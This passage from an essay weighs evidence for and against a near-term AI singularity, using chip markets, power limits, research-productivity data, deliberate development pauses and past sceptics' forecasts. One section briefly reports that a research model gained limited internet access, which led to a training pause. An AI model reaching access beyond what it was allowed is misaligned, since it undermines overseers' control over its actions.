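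| Problem | Rents for running chips | Chips in storage | Use by customers who pay the full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power shortage | Rise | Many | Limited by supply |
| Financing slump | Could go either way | Few | Keeps growing |
| Temporary glut | Fall | Some | Keeps growing |
| No good use for chips | Fall | Many | Falls |

Only the problem in the last row, that nobody can use the chips well, would confirm Vinge's chain. In October the problem looked like a power shortage, but in late November it looks more like the start of a glut. The column for use by paying customers is the most informative, but it is also the hardest to fill in because AI companies rarely publish what it costs them to serve a customer.

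### A slump in financing

Share prices have fallen more widely than rents. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index lost 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), attributed the fall to worries about financing, about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction, and about returns on AI spending, though only the last of these concerns whether the chips are useful.

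The Bank of England gave a related warning in late November. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. Trouble at one company then spreads easily to others. Circular deals also make chip sales weaker evidence of demand, because the seller has funded some of the purchases.

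A market crash would delay AI without showing that the technology had failed. The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and telecommunications companies left much of their new optical fibre unused for years. But internet use kept growing throughout, and later services used the spare fibre.

*From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that effective computation grows tenfold a year, with growth in spending contributing a factor of 2.5. If spending stayed level, effective computation would grow fourfold a year, and a thousandfold gain would take roughly five years instead of three. The delay would be longer if spending fell, or if better methods depend on ever larger training runs, as some of the evidence on software progress suggests.

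### Chips without electricity

Amazon is storing racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips in warehouses because the data centres meant for them have space but not enough power, according to internal documents that Business Insider obtained and 龙 describes. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of these racks in August and about $3 billion worth a month after that. It says that keeping hardware near a site until power arrives is good business practice.

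One company now takes ownership of racks before they reach a data centre, so that rivals cannot get them first. Nvidia's revenue can therefore grow while the chips it sold sit idle. The number of chips running is a better measure of available computing power than the number sold.

Electricity supply could limit growth in computing power if present trends continued. If the computing power in operation grows 2.5-fold a year and chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, electricity use has to grow almost 1.8-fold a year, or tenfold in four years. Amazon operates 13.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States and has another 44 gigawatts in development. Completing all of it would multiply the total by 4.2, enough for about two and a half years of growth at that rate. Not all of this capacity is for AI, and Amazon would have to finish all of it within that time to keep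 pace. A single project can take about that long. In West Texas, where plumbers and electricians are in short supply, Amazon has had to pay to house construction workers for the two or three years until the work is done.

A power shortage therefore supports "not soon", and it is the closest to taking effect of the physical limits discussed here. It provides little evidence about "not by this path", because high rents show that people have uses for more computation than they can get. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone, if one is possible, would also need no additional electricity.

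### Are ideas getting harder to find?

If each discovery makes the next one harder, research might slow down however many machines take part. The main evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who divided the growth rate in a field by the number of researchers working on it:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

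The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average income of highly educated workers, so spending on equipment counts as additional researchers.

Their best-known case is Moore's law. Doubling transistor density every two years means growth of about 35% a year, but the research effort behind it rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. Narrower and broader definitions of chip research give declines by factors of 8 to 26, and counting only Intel's spending gives a factor of 347. Research productivity for crop seeds fell by about 5% a year. Across the whole American economy, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, mostly because research effort rose 23-fold while growth did not speed up. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) uses the economy-wide trend, in which research productivity halves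 about every 13 years, to question forecasts that AI will transform growth.

The finding is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems. The exponent r from the discussion of automated research, which is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, can be estimated for chips too. Density doubled about 21.5 times in those 43 years, while yearly research effort rose 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. If cumulative effort grew about as fast as yearly effort, r was about 5, and even Intel's figures give 2.5. An explosion needs an r above 1, so even though research productivity fell, chip research could have exploded if machines had done all of it and their number had grown in step with chip performance.

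For the American economy as a whole, r looks much lower. If total factor productivity grew by about 1.5% a year, it doubled roughly one and a half times while research effort doubled four and a half times, which gives an r of about a third. Bloom's data is therefore stronger evidence against an economic singularity than against an explosion in computing.

Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* uses Intel to argue that feedback need not lead to a takeoff. Intel uses its existing processors to design better ones, yet the time between doublings stayed roughly constant. But people still did much of the work, and their number grew slowly, so the absence of an explosion under partial automation does not settle what would happen under complete automation.

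Naam also supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with the square of the intelligence being designed. An AI twice as intelligent as its makers could then design a successor 41% better than itself, which could design one 19% better, and all the later gains together would add up to no more than another doubling. The gains are limited because each machine stops after one design. If the machines kept working and building on earlier research, the same rule would make intelligence rise at a constant rate without limit. There would be no explosion, but machines could still far exceed human ability.

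Some critics reject the way Bloom and colleagues measure progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* asks why anyone should expect a constant number of researchers to produce exponential growth. Each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the one before, so researchers in 2014 were adding roughly 160,000 times as many per head as those in 1971. This is a fair objection to saying that progress has become "harder". But the growth rate is still the right measure for a singularity, because hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, has a rising growth rate.

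A more serious criticism is that Bloom and colleagues inferred the number of new ideas from growth instead of counting them. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracked American firms' patents over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending had risen. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* puts the rise for the average firm at 50% since 1977, though the data vary so much that it might be zero. Likely breakthroughs, meaning patents that differed from earlier ones but resembled later ones, tripled per dollar of research. But firms with a given patent record grew more slowly than before. Asterisk suggests that markets have become worse at rewarding innovative firms, so the best firms take customers from the rest more slowly than they used to.

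Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, because companies also file them to protect themselves in court. But EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that the dispute matters for AI. Adding a vast number of artificial researchers should raise growth if Bloom and colleagues are right, but if Fort and colleagues are right, it might produce a great many inventions that the economy is slow to use. That outcome would be compatible with Good's intelligence explosion but would delay an economic singularity.

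AI has not yet clearly reversed the trend. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) finds at least five measures of research productivity in the literature, and they do not rise and fall together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that AI systems can in some situations predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed, and this should reduce wasted effort. It also notes that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open whether the growing need for resources is already slowing AI research or automation will dramatically raise its productivity first.

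By Bloom's method, research productivity might appear to fall even during the fastest progress on record. Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. If its research spending grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with the industry's spending on hardware, its research effort more than tripled between the midpoints of the two periods, so progress per unit of effort fell by over 40%. A better sign that the singularity is not arriving would be a slowdown in progress while the numbers of people, AI agents and chips were all still growing.

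### Slowing down on purpose

Developers can also flatten a trend by choice. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short in tests of whether it behaved as intended, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

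The pauses were too short to matter much in yearly figures. Even if both had stopped all progress at OpenAI, the company would have lost about 7% of a year. Withholding finished models could distort public data far more. If the time horizon of a company's best internal model kept doubling every 131 days but the company released nothing for a year, the public record would show no progress while the true figure grew almost sevenfold.

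Comparing developers helps distinguish a deliberate slowdown from a technical limit. A limit on current methods should affect all developers at about the same time, including those that have promised no restraint, while a pause at one company should not change its rivals' progress. The comparison would fail if every leading company accepted a common cap, such as the one OpenAI has proposed, because their publicly measured progress would then level off together.

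Companies' explanations for withholding a model also need checking. A developer with a disappointing model has a reason to call it too dangerous to release, since that sounds better to investors. Outside evaluators with access to the model could test its abilities to determine whether the claim is true.

A deliberate slowdown in AI development, if it lasts, is evidence that a singularity will not arrive soon. A binding ten-year international halt would make one much less likely during that time, but it would not show whether a singularity is possible.

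### "All the symptoms are absent"

In 2013, twenty years after Vinge's essay, the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling gave one of the most confident negative assessments of the singularity. He wrote in a short piece for Edge, an online magazine of ideas, "It's just not happening. All the symptoms are absent," and, unlike most sceptics, he named the symptoms he meant.

| Sterling's claim in 2013 | Reading in December 2026 |
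|---|---|
| Hardware is not accelerating beyond all hope of control | AI computing power tripled in 2025, but its growth rate is falling and buyers still decide how much to build |
| Machines are no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s | No accepted test exists |
| Phones and cloud services are nothing like machine minds with the computing power of a brain | By one estimate, ten H100 chips have that power |
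| A singularity has no business model | Nvidia's data-centre sales reached $107.6 billion in a quarter |
| Nobody who matters sees any reason to create one | OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Society is getting technical riches that it never properly absorbs | Partly true: 16% of US employees use AI daily |

Zorpette and Horgan estimate that the brain performs ten quadrillion operations a second, based on a quadrillion connections that are each active about ten times a second. An H100 chip can perform roughly one quadrillion operations a second. Japan's K computer passed ten quadrillion in 2011, so on this estimate the raw computing power already existed when Sterling wrote. But computing power alone is not enough to produce a mind, and other researchers think the brain does far more computation than this.

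Sterling was most clearly wrong about money and motives. He wrote that Google would never finance such a thing because it was a commercial enterprise. Google bought DeepMind, a company founded to build general AI, a year later. Naam likewise argued that very little work on strong AI was under way because incentives were lacking. Both writers were thinking of conscious machines, for which there is still little demand, but customers turned out to want machines that can do intellectual work.

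Vinge also overlooked a sign that was not on his lists. In late 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, using two graphics chips designed for computer games. Few people outside the field noticed, but the result started the wave of investment that led to today's models.

Sterling's reading was correct as a claim that no singularity would arrive within ten years, but it gave much less support to the view that nothing was happening. Even if a singularity were due in, say, 2035, an observer in 2013 would probably have found most of the symptoms missing, so their absence was weak evidence about anything beyond the next few years.

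### If 2030 passes

In 2008 Vinge stood by his forecast that, barring a catastrophe, the singularity would arrive by 2030. If 2030 passes with neither a singularity nor a catastrophe, his forecast will have failed. How much else this would show about the singularity depends on what a person believed beforehand.

Suppose one person gives a singularity a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a 50% chance of arriving later and a 20% chance of never arriving. If 2030 passes without one, the probability of "never" rises to 20 ÷ 70, or 29%. For another person who starts with 90%, 7% and 3%, "never" rises tenfold to 30%. The missed date should therefore trouble confident believers far more than people who were unsure, though both would still think a later singularity was more likely than none. Brooks, who wrote in 2008 that he strongly suspected general AI would not arrive before 2030, would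 have no reason to change his mind.

A missed date would matter less than what had happened by then. If AI systems took over all the research at several companies in 2028, and progress then slowed for two years even though the companies kept adding chips, r would very probably be below 1, which would be strong evidence against an intelligence explosion by this path. If no company had automated its research by 2030, Good's mechanism would still be untested, and the missed date would mainly show that forecasters had misjudged how long automation takes.
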